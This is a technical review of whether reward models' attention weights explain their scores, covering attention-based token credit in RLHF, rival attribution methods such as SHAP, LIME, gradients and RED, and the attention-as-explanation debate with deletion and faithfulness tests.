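Average accuracy on six benchmark categories rose from 64.8 to 68.1 per cent. The largest gain was in reasoning (61.4 to 67.2) and the smallest in RMB's helpfulness pairs (56.7 to 57.1). The method worked best when it matched only the top layer. This does not support reading attention there, because the trained model still processes each response alone and in one direction, so many of the links it learned to simulate play no part in the score. The improvement must come from how training changed the network's internal vectors, so the simulated map helps training but does not describe how the model reaches its scores.

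### The missing comparison with marked errors

Neither paper records where the errors are. Dou and colleagues treat the response as a single block, and Zang's stages span prompt and response regardless of content. No published study appears to compare final-layer attention in a language-model reward model with errors that annotators marked or experimenters inserted. Without such a comparison, even the first of the three questions about a heat map, whether attention falls on the error, has no measured answer for these models.

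A simple experiment could test whether attention is sensitive to errors. Researchers would take responses with a known error span, record the last token's attention weights in the last few layers, and compare the share of attention on the error with the share on its correction. Because the correction replaces the error in the same response, the comparison controls for position, sentence structure and, if both have the same number of tokens, length. A higher share for the error across many responses and several models would show that attention is sensitive to errors.

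*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar test on models that learn a reward for each token from expert solutions. The researchers corrupted solutions to school-level maths problems and found that the largest drop in reward from one token to the next fell close to the inserted error more often than chance would predict. One could score the peak of an attention map in the same way, but the result for token rewards does not carry over to attention, because these models, unlike standard reward models, learned to produce a value at every token.

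The nearest comparison with human judgement comes from *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), which recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read and compared pairs of chatbot responses. It correlated the time people spent on each word with the attention that word received in various language models, including three reward models. The ordinary pretrained version of Llama 3.1 generally matched human reading better than the Llama-based reward model. For all three reward models, the match improved when the input included the prompt as well as the response.

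Reading time is a poor substitute for marked errors. People linger on long or unfamiliar words whether or not they are wrong, and reading time correlated with word length at 0.43. The attention measure also favours long words because it adds up the weights of all the tokens in a word, so some of the match may be due to length alone. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues counted the attention each word received from every position, picked the best-matching layer for each model and left out special tokens. A map of the last token's attention in the last layer could look quite different. The developer of the Llama-based reward model trained its output layers on top of a frozen network. That training cannot have changed the attention weights, so their match with human reading can't be used to infer what the output layers learned to penalise.

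*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) measured attention to false statements directly in models that generate text. The prompts state a false claim in the first person and then ask whether the speaker believes it. The study recorded the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. In all ten models tested, this share was higher when the model answered incorrectly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. Longer claims can receive more attention just because they have more tokens, so the study also fitted a regression that included claim length. A study of marked errors in reward models would need the same control.

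*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examines routine task requests containing a false claim, which a model may correct or let pass. In layers 19 to 27, attention to the claim was 2 to 2.3 times as high when the model let it pass as when the model corrected it. In early layers, it was only about 0.6 times as high. The model's internal vectors for the claim were nearly identical in both cases, and the model assigned the false wording the same probability.

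In these generative models, heavy attention to a falsehood in the later layers accompanied a failure to act on it. The equivalent in a reward model would be a wrong date that stands out on the heat map in exactly the responses where correcting it leaves the score unchanged. Reward models may behave differently, since they produce a score rather than a reply.

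## Attention used to divide a reward among tokens

The best practical case for reading attention as an explanation comes from training. In one experiment, using a reward model's last-layer attention weights to decide which tokens to reward worked much better than treating all tokens alike. If the weights had nothing to do with what affects the score, this method should have worked no better.

### Attention Based Credit

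In ordinary RLHF, the language model receives its score only at the last token of a response, so the training algorithm has to estimate which of several hundred word choices led to it. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra output called the value head to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. If the rewards from a token onwards exceed the prediction, PPO makes that token more likely. The predictions are hard to learn when the whole reward comes at the end.

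Chan and colleagues pay out the reward along the way instead. Their method, Attention Based Credit, starts from the last token's head-averaged weights in the last layer, discards those on the prompt, and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1 over the response. Each token receives

token reward = weight × final score

Attention divides an adjustable fraction β of the score among the tokens, and the rest arrives at the end, as in the ordinary scheme. In the Llama reward model that Dou and colleagues measured, the response received 11 per cent of the attention in the last four layers, so rescaling would multiply each weight by about nine.

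Chan's team tried the method on three tasks. GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, learned to summarise Reddit posts. A 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model learned to answer questions, with a reward model trained on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They compared attention with ordinary RLHF and with a uniform split, which gives every token the same share of the reward. The table shows each method's reward averaged over training, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Both fast learning and a high final reward raise this average.

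| Task | Attention | Ordinary RLHF | Uniform split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language-model judge chose the attention-trained dialogue model's answers over those of the ordinary RLHF model 69.32 per cent of the time.

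### Why the split need not be accurate

Token rewards that add up to the final score leave the ranking of finished responses as it was. Suppose the Apollo answer scores 3.1 with the wrong year and 3.9 with the right one. However the weights fall, the first answer collects 3.1 in total and the second 3.9, because

sum of (weight × score) = score × (sum of weights) = score

A language model that earns the most reward under the old scheme therefore also earns the most under the new one. This holds whether the weights come from attention, are random, or put the entire reward on the first comma.

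Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument, which has a gap. They rely on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, which allows extra rewards if each one equals the change in some "potential", a number that depends only on the current state (here, the text so far). They use the final score multiplied by the sum of the weights up to that point as the potential. But neither the score nor the weights exist until the response is finished. "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July" can continue with 1968 or 1969, and the two continuations have different scores and attention maps, so the unfinished sentence has no single potential.

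The paper deals with this by using the completion that the current language model would go on to write, which makes the potential depend on the model being trained. Whenever the model picks a token it would not normally pick, the expected completion changes, and the change in potential no longer equals the weight times the score.

The argument from sums avoids the problem. It holds even when β = 1, the case in which attention divides the whole score and Chan and colleagues say their own result fails. But it requires later rewards to count as much as earlier ones, as they do in these experiments.

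The guarantee is sound, but it does not establish whether the weights are right. It applies to the best possible model, which training never quite reaches, and the split can still affect how fast training moves and where it stops. Weights can therefore improve training without describing the reward model at all. In *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a small separate network learns the weights during training, without token-level labels. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1 within each sentence.

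### What the gains show

In dialogue, dividing the reward evenly among tokens raised the average from 5.78 to 6.44, and using attention to divide it added another 0.11. The even split, which contains no information about the words, therefore accounts for 86 per cent of the total gain. On summaries, the three methods' results are too close to tell apart.

Chan and colleagues think the dialogue result arose because frequent rewards make the value head's predictions easier, and its prediction error did fall sharply. A test with film reviews also supports this. When they forced the model to write longer reviews, ordinary RLHF often collapsed partway through training, while every method that spread the reward out, including the uniform split, stayed stable. The 69.32 per cent preference comes from comparing attention only with ordinary RLHF. Without the same comparison for the uniform split, one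 can't tell how much of the preference depends on where the attention fell.

On the film reviews, by contrast, attention beat the uniform split by 1.72, far outside the confidence intervals, and the uniform split did worse than ordinary RLHF. Attention reached ordinary RLHF's best level in fewer than half the steps. The researchers also tried taking the weights from the model writing the reviews instead of the reward model. These weights did slightly better than the uniform split but only about as well as ordinary RLHF, so the reward model's weights seem to contain information beyond which words generally matter.

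This is good evidence that attention can be informative about a score, but much weaker evidence about errors, because a film review written to be positive has no right answer. The classifier responds to sentiment, and a few words such as "wonderful" may determine the score. The weights don't have to fall on those words to reward them. Language models often gather information about sentiment at the next comma or full stop, and PPO passes part of a token's reward back to the tokens just before it, so a high weight on the full stop after "wonderful" would still reward "wonderful".

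Chan and colleagues did not shuffle the weights among the tokens of each review, which would have been a useful control. If the gain survived shuffling, it would come from having a few large rewards and many small ones, not from which words received them. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the match between weights and positions matters for its method, but that method uses gradients instead of attention.

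### One sign for every token

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. If the Apollo answer scores 3.1 and the wrong year has a weight of 0.4, the year receives a reward of +1.24, probably the largest in the response. PPO compares rewards with predictions, so a positive reward does not always make a token more likely. But the split does not mark the year as an error, and when the score is positive, a larger weight on the error gives it a larger reward.

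Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats good and bad parts of a response alike, but say that a response with both will tend to score near zero, which leaves little reward to misplace. This assumes that zero means "neither good nor bad", but a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point. Subtracting 4 from every score would change the Apollo answer's score to −0.9 and the year's share to −0.36. In ordinary RLHF, the value head would learn the shift.

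The film-review reward does have a natural zero. It is the classifier's output for "positive" minus its output for "negative", so zero means the classifier is undecided. This may be one reason attention did best on that task.

### SHAP and LIME against attention

If attention lacks a sign, one remedy is to use an attribution method whose scores can be positive or negative. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied two such methods, SHAP and LIME, to reward models in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. Both methods hide some of the words, score the rest, and repeat for many combinations.

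LIME fits a simple linear formula to the results, with one coefficient per token. SHAP averages how much the score changes when a token joins each possible set of the others. In Koo and colleagues' toy example, "I like apples" scores 2.1. On its own, "apples" scores 1.2. Adding it to "I" raises the score by 1.0, adding it to "like" raises it by 1.2, and adding it to both also raises it by 1.2. SHAP gives these four cases weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so "apples" receives

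1.2/3 + 1.0/6 + 1.2/6 + 1.2/3 = 1.17

"I" receives 0.32 and "like" 0.62, and the three values add up to 2.1, apart from rounding. The number of word sets doubles with every extra token, so in practice the researchers used a variant for which the computation needed grows with the square of the length.

They trained chatbots on two datasets. For HH-RLHF they used the same models as Chan and colleagues, and for UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, they used small Llama 3.2 models. In the table, "reward" is the average score on test prompts, and "wins" is the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the chatbot to the model before RLHF. MT-Bench tests multi-turn conversation and is scored out of ten.

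| Method | HH-RLHF reward | HH-RLHF wins | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback wins | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 5.94 | 48.7 | 4.35 | 57.6 | 7.17 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4 | 4.42 | 61.4 | 7.28 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0 | 4.46 | 53.8 | 7.81 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4 | 4.46 | 59.2 | 7.28 |
| SHAP + LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3 | 4.51 | 64.8 | 7.61 |
| SHAP + LIME + attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0 | 4.44 | 59.6 | 7.38 |

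Attention gave the highest reward on HH-RLHF among the untuned methods and the most wins on UltraFeedback, but SHAP and LIME did better on other measures. The best results came from combining SHAP and LIME, using a search procedure to choose how much weight each got. Adding attention to that pair lowered all five figures. Koo and colleagues attribute this to the search, which had more settings to explore in the same 25 trials, so it isn't clear evidence against attention. The study doesn't test dividing the reward equally among tokens either.

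The comparison is also a weaker test of signed credit than it appears. The researchers pass the SHAP or LIME values through a softmax, which makes them all positive, and then multiply the results by the final score. This works badly when the final score is negative. Suppose a response scores −2, with a correct clause contributing +0.5 and a wrong date −2.5. The softmax gives the clause a weight of 0.95 and the date 0.05. The clause then receives −1.9 and the date −0.1, so almost all of the penalty falls on the correct clause.

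Koo and colleagues inspected a coloured example, in which nearly all the methods put weight on the final token, and concluded that individual methods, including attention, often fail to match what people see as relevant. They did not compare any of the methods' weights with marked errors. They also cited Jain and Wallace's 2019 argument that attention may not explain a model's output.

### Crediting changes in the running score

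Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, keep the sign by a simpler method. They apply the reward head after every token and credit each token with the change:

token reward = r(text up to this token) − r(text up to the previous token)

If the running score falls from 2.0 to 1.2 when "1968" appears, the year receives −0.8. The changes add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to it, so subtracting it doesn't change how the responses rank. The potential argument holds here because the running score depends only on the text so far.

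The next table shows the average test reward on two tasks, answering questions and summarising Reddit posts. RLOO is an alternative to PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt.

| Task, starting model and algorithm | Ordinary | Attention | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA, PPO | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Questions, LLaMA, RLOO | −0.079 | −0.724 | 0.253 |
| Questions, Llama 3, PPO | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
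| Summaries, LLaMA, PPO | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Summaries, LLaMA, RLOO | 0.202 | 0.197 | 0.205 |
| Summaries, Llama 3, PPO | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |

Attention came last in all six rows. With Llama 3 on the question task, it ended slightly below the model's score before any reinforcement learning (2.513). GPT-4's judgements were less one-sided. On summaries with LLaMA and PPO, the attention-trained model beat the starting model 60.5 per cent of the time, against 56.5 per cent for ordinary PPO. These results are hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' finding that attention never did worse than ordinary RLHF. The mismatch may arise because the base models and settings differ, or because researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

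Li and colleagues suggest that attention failed because the weights do not capture what the reward model credits. But when they added random noise to RED's token rewards, as large as the ordinary variation between tokens, and corrected the last reward to keep the total fixed, training still beat ordinary RLHF. If inaccurate credit can improve training, inaccuracy alone does not explain why attention did worse than giving tokens no individual credit. The kind of inaccuracy may matter, because random noise averages out over many responses, whereas attention may give high weight to the same uninformative tokens every time.

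RED's credit may also be wrong, because it relies on the reward model's output at earlier positions, which Nikulkov found to be unreliable in standard models. An error may also not affect the running score until the full stop or the next sentence, in which case RED would assign the penalty to the later token. Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, where "Yes" gets the most credit, but they did not check whether drops in the score matched known errors.

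### Weights from a judge's verdict

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, take their weights from an ordinary language model prompted to read two responses and answer "A" or "B" for the better one, so the model has no reward head. They record the last-layer attention from the verdict token to each token of the two responses, average it over heads, and repeat this with the responses in the opposite order. They then rescale the weights to sum to 1 within each response and reset the weight of the first token, which acts as an attention sink, to the average.

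The weights are then used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to the starting model, and counts every token equally. The weighted version gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention. Ordinary DPO is therefore equivalent to dividing the reward equally among tokens, which makes it a useful comparison for the weighted version.

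The weighted version beat ordinary DPO on one of two benchmarks from each starting model. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, it won 60.8 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons after a correction for length, against 49.0 per cent for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it won 52.1 per cent against 54.0. Starting from a less polished version of Llama 3, it won 21.6 per cent against 22.9 on AlpacaEval and 49.7 per cent against 38.5 on Arena-Hard. The DPO models came from an earlier project with its own training settings, so the weights may not account for the whole difference.

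The tokens with the highest average weights include "True", "False", "Yes", "No" and "Neutral", which could determine whether an answer is correct. But their high weights may only reflect short responses. The weights in each response sum to 1, so a one-word answer gets nearly all the weight whatever the judge attends to. Labels such as "Neutral" and "POS" suggest that many of these tokens come from classification tasks with very short answers. A high weight on "True" also doesn't show whether "True" was the right answer.

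Several variations show that attention weights can help training without explaining a model's judgement. Attention rollout did worse than raw attention, scoring 54.8 per cent on AlpacaEval, although it had tracked word-replacement effects much better in one of Abnar and Zuidema's tests. Restoring the attention sink hardly changed the AlpacaEval score (61.1 per cent). The strongest evidence is that the less polished Llama did better when it trained on attention weights from the Instruct model than on its own, rising from 21.6 to 27.0 per cent on AlpacaEval and from 49.7 to 58.2 on Arena-Hard. Those weights came from another model, so they can't have helped by describing the less polished Llama's own judgements.

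Huang and colleagues cite the dispute over whether attention can serve as an explanation, and state that they do not assume the weights are interpretable. They publish the tokens with the highest weights and two coloured examples, but no comparison with marked errors.

### Gradients and a test of signed credit

Gradient methods ask directly how the score would change if a token changed. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, apply one, called P2T, to process reward models. They define a token's influence as the step's reward minus the reward with that token replaced by an uninformative one. Calculating this exactly would take one run of the model per token, so they estimate it for all tokens at once:

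influence ≈ gradient · (token's vector − neutral token's vector)

The gradient is with respect to the token's input vector. A negative influence means the token lowers the reward. Unlike a last-layer attention weight, influence accounts for the token's effect through every layer, but it is a linear estimate, which can be poor for a change as large as swapping one word for another.

Wu and colleagues tested whether keeping the sign of each token's influence helps. The standard version of P2T ignores the sign and gives each token its step's reward plus an adjustment proportional to the size of its influence, so in a step with a negative reward the most influential tokens are penalised most. The signed version gives a bonus to tokens that raise the step's reward and a penalty to tokens that lower it. The figures are average accuracies on seven maths benchmarks for a Qwen model with 7 billion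 parameters.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer only | 48.0 |
| Plus the step's reward, equal for every token | 50.6 |
| Plus signed token influence | 52.6 |
| Plus size of token influence, sign dropped | 53.8 |

Signed credit did better than an equal split but worse than the standard version, which has no sign. This is some evidence against the view that the most informative attribution should also train best, because the standard version leaves out whether a token raised or lowered the reward and, in a bad step, penalises both kinds equally heavily. Wu and colleagues suggest that signed credit did worse because the positive and negative amounts within a step do not balance. Noise in the estimated signs could be another reason, and with only one figure per version, the 1.2-point gap could partly be chance.

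The choice of neutral token affected accuracy more than the sign did. Accuracy was 53.8 per cent with the model's padding token but fell to 50.3 per cent with the end-of-response token, slightly below the accuracy of the equal split. The end-of-response token is closely tied to what a process reward model evaluates, so swapping it in adds its own signal.

Wu and colleagues call the tokens that P2T penalises most in a wrong step the "culprits". Their evidence is the accuracy of the trained models, and they don't check whether those tokens match marked mistakes. They also don't compare P2T with attention, so the study can't show which locates errors better.

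Hu and colleagues use the sign in a way that avoids the reversal in Koo and colleagues' softmax. They start from GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several responses to one prompt and gives every token in a response the same coefficient, which is positive if the response is above average and negative if it is below. From the reward model's gradients, they estimate whether making each token more likely would raise the reward. They multiply this estimate by the response's coefficient before applying the softmax. In a below-average response, training therefore pushes down most strongly on the probabilities of the tokens with the most harmful estimated effect on the reward. The method beat GRPO on average in all four settings they tried, with Qwen and Llama models.

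### Locating the errors first

Developers who want to penalise a particular mistake can also find it without using attention. *BALTO* (2026) uses an evaluator that extracts the claims in a response, checks them, and returns the wrong passages. A program then matches each passage to the tokens of the response. If it can't isolate the smallest wrong part, it marks the whole claim. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o picks out passages by quoting them exactly, and only about 30 per cent of tokens receive a nonzero reward.

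Both methods need a separate model that can recognise mistakes, which dividing the reward by attention was meant to avoid. Researchers could easily use the passages these methods mark to measure how much of an attention-based reward falls on errors, and whether that is more than a uniform split would put there. The studies that divide rewards by attention report only how well the trained models perform.

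## How attention is tested as an explanation

Direct tests of attention as an explanation go back to a dispute that began in 2019 over text classifiers built on recurrent networks. These networks read a text word by word and update a hidden state at each step. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the states, and a small output layer turns the average into a prediction. The classifiers have only one set of attention weights, so researchers didn't have to choose which layer or head to examine.

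### Correlation and substitution

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

To test the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text in three ways: by attention weight, by the gradient for each word (with the attention weights held fixed) and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the average tau was 0.37 between the attention and gradient rankings and about 0.30 between the attention and leave-one-out rankings. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, both figures were below 0.15. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed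 much better with each other than with the attention ranking.

The correlation between attention weights and gradients depended heavily on the encoder. On film reviews, it rose to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately. They suggest that the correlation is lower with recurrent networks because each hidden state contains information from other words, while the heat map shows its weight on a single word.

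To test the second expectation, the researchers kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the output, even when one word had originally held a large share of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was 0.01 both times. The search found very different weights for many texts in every dataset.

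In one exception, a classifier inferred from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, and changing its attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive. A reward model that marked a response down for a single wrong word would be more like this classifier than like one classifying a typical film review.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In 84 to 90 per cent of cases across four datasets, neither this nor removing a random weight changed the decision. When only one of the two removals changed it, that was usually the removal of the largest weight, so the weights did contain some information. But in ten of the sixteen models that mix information between words, removing weights in order of gradient rather than size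 changed the decision with fewer removals for more than half of the texts.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the substitution test. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, and its other parts are trained together with them. Jain and Wallace had set the weights directly, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

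"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions. The first is to retrain the classifier with equal attention weights on all words. On one set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1) was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones. If a task hardly needs attention, finding other weights that give the same prediction is weak evidence about whether attention explains the model's predictions. On the task of detecting diabetes from patient records, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

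The second test measures how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights stayed similar on short film reviews, but varied so much on notes from patients without diabetes that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found looked less remarkable.

In the third test, a simpler model that sees each word in isolation receives fixed attention weights from elsewhere. If these weights help it classify texts, they must contain information about which words are useful. The fourth trains a whole network to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's:

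loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

Here λ sets how strongly training pushes the new network's attention away from the original's. On long film reviews, one network trained this way reached an F1 of 0.906, about the same as the original. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.41, where the maximum is 0.69. A single trained model can therefore keep the original's predictions with considerably different attention, though the difference is smaller than the text-by-text search had suggested.

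The table shows how well the simpler model did with weights from different sources, including an imitating network of this kind.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
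| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did best on three tasks and almost tied for best on the fourth, so they are not arbitrary. They mark words that are useful for the task, but the results don't show that the classifier relied on those words. Weights based on words a person highlighted might do just as well. Similarly, a reward model's attention could help a second model find errors even if those errors didn't affect the reward model's own score.

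Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their imitating networks are a concern for anyone who wants a faithful one. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, object that changing the training objective produces a different model, which can't be used to judge whether the original's attention was faithful. They add that the correlation test is weak evidence for or against faithfulness, since nobody has shown that gradients are faithful.

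### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why a developer who wants to know which input words mattered would use attention. Gradients and related methods exist for this purpose and usually follow the computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe only one point in that computation. Using attention takes less compute, but gradients need only one extra backward pass through the network.

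This argument applies well to reward models. A reward model outputs a single number, so it is clear what to take the gradient of, and multiplying that gradient by a token's input vector gives the token a signed score. Bastings and Filippova concede that some of these methods are also unreliable, and that a list of word scores explains a prediction only in a narrow sense.

The best defence of attention as an explanation is to learn which heads to rely on. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) delete random parts of a language model's input and measure how the probability of the model's response changes. They then fit one coefficient per head so that a weighted sum of the attention weights predicts these changes. The fitted coefficients can be applied to new texts without further deletions. Their method, AT2, performed about as well as methods that require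 many deletions for every text, even where a plain average over heads was quite inaccurate.

AT2 shows that attention weights contain usable information about what affects the output. But extracting that information requires deletions, and the usual heat map is made without them. A further difficulty for reward models is that each head's coefficient is the same for every token. If a head attends to a correct date in one response and a wrong date in another, its coefficient gives both dates the same sign.

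### Deleting words

Deletion is also the most common way to check an explanation. One version removes the words that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes (comprehensiveness). Another keeps only those words and measures how close the output stays to the original (sufficiency). Both usually compare the result with what happens when random words are removed or kept.

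The weakness of removing words is that the resulting texts are unlike anything in the training data. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) describes a sentiment classifier that rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99.1 per cent positive. Replacing the three most important words with an "unknown" token lowered this to 71.7 per cent. Replacing two more, so that only "words" was left, raised it to 94.8 per cent. The classifier still had to score a text that no longer meant anything, and the score happened to be positive.

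Models also differ in how they respond to damaged text. Crothers and colleagues compared two classifiers that were almost equally accurate at detecting toxic comments. Masking words one at a time left one classifier's verdict unchanged for 9 per cent of comments and the other's for 86 per cent. They recommend using deletion scores to compare explanations of the same model, but not to compare models.

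The problem with deleting words is worse for reward models because they may respond to the damage this does. Removing "landed" from the Apollo answer breaks the grammar and shortens the text, and either change could affect the score. Correcting "1968" to "1969" leaves the grammar and length unchanged.

Two recent papers control deletion tests more carefully. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves every token in place but prevents other positions from attending to the ones under test, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, control how much of the text survives. An earlier sufficiency measure gave last-layer attention a score of 0.052 on film reviews and random attributions a score of 0.132, but the random attributions kept 80 words on average,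 while attention kept 17.

Huang and Chan compared explanations of two decoder models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with the amount of text equalised. On average over five datasets, words with high last-layer attention preserved more of the output than random words did (sufficiency was 0.493 against 0.427 in one model and 0.461 against 0.365 in the other). Removing the high-attention words did about as much damage as removing random ones (comprehensiveness was 0.768 against 0.779 and 0.507 against 0.499).

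This is much closer to a reward model's heat map than the recurrent classifiers are. Comprehensiveness is also the more relevant of the two measures, because a penalty depends on what happens to the score when the error is removed. However, the models were generating text rather than scoring it.

### Masking and retraining

A remedy that takes more computation is to train the model on masked texts. Madsen and colleagues mask the 10 per cent of words that an explanation ranks highest in each text and train a new model on the result. They then compute the explanation again for the new model, mask another 10 per cent, and repeat. If the explanation is faithful, accuracy should fall faster than when they mask random words.

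Recomputing the explanation after each round of masking and retraining accounts for repeated information. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a model could still recognise the sentiment. A faithful explanation of the retrained model should then mark "liked" as important, and the next round masks it.

The researchers express the result as a score. Zero means no better than random masking, and 100 means that accuracy drops immediately to what it would be with every word masked. Attention in recurrent classifiers scored 30 on long film reviews, 37 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and between 67 and 78 on three sets of artificial questions. On short film reviews it scored 16, compared with 38 for integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. On the anaemia notes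 it scored 8. The researchers conclude that attention can be faithful, depending on the task and the model.

The method does not transfer easily to a reward model. Each round would require retraining a model with billions of parameters, and the result would describe the architecture and the task, not the particular reward model an auditor wants to understand. Madsen and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a transformer with many heads and layers, but left out its attention because there is no agreed way to reduce so many weights to one score per word.

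### A needle in a haystack

Another approach is to use a text whose important words are known in advance. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence containing a made-up password in a long, irrelevant passage and asked a language model for the password. They then measured the share of total importance that each of seven attribution methods assigned to the hidden sentence, the question and the opening instructions, which they called the hit ratio.

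The table gives the results they list for Llama 2 7B. The last row is their own method, ABO.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens (%) | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal importance for every token | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Size of gradient | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Input × gradient | 12.2 | 1.7 |
| TDD (token distributions) | 15.6 | 3.4 |
| TokenSHAP (Shapley values) | 17.7 | 5.2 |
| AtMan (suppressing attention) | 19.9 | 4.3 |
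| AT2 (learned head coefficients) | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 |

All the methods placed most of the importance on irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues found that much of it went to common words such as "the" and to breaks between sentences. The collapse in accuracy they describe for longer texts is partly a result of how they measure it. The relevant parts contain about 75 tokens whether the text has 1,000 tokens or 4,000, so adding irrelevant text lowers the hit ratio even if a method distinguishes relevant from irrelevant tokens just as well. With AT2, the average relevant token received 3.3 times as much importance as the average irrelevant one in the shorter text and 3.7 times as much in the longer one. Input × gradient did get worse, falling below the equal split.

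ABO looks for small additions to the attention scores, one per input token, that make the answer more probable. The idea came from an experiment in which three hidden sentences gave contradictory passwords. When Zhang and colleagues increased the attention on the second sentence, the probability of its password rose from about 14 to about 40 per cent, and the model changed its answer.

More attention does not always have such an effect. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased small decoders' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 per cent. They found no significant benefit in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and in OPT the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They confirmed the increase only for tokens a short distance back, so the result is less certain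 for distant ones. Both experiments fit the contribution formula, in which a weight matters only in proportion to what the position supplies.

### What carries over to a decoder

The correlations found in the recurrent classifiers do not apply to reward models. The mixing of information between positions is still a problem, though, and probably a worse one, because a Llama 3 8B model does it in 32 layers instead of one. According to *LLMs Explain't* (2026), earlier work on transformers makes it unclear whether vectors in the later layers consistently correspond to individual words.

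The finding that some classifiers hardly need attention applies only partly to reward models. Bastings and Filippova note that uniform weights severely damage a translation model. In a decoder, information passes between positions only through attention, so uniform weights in every layer would probably make a reward model useless. Uniform weights in the last layer alone might do little harm, since the last token's vector already contains what earlier layers added.

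Attention would easily fail the substitution test in the last layer of a reward model, because many different sets of weights can produce the same total. In the invented example with the start token, the correct clause and the wrong date, weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 gave a total of −0.30. Weights of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15 give the same total but make the clause the darkest part of the map. With 500 tokens there are far more such combinations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is therefore even stronger here, because the alternatives would exist whether or not the original map was informative.

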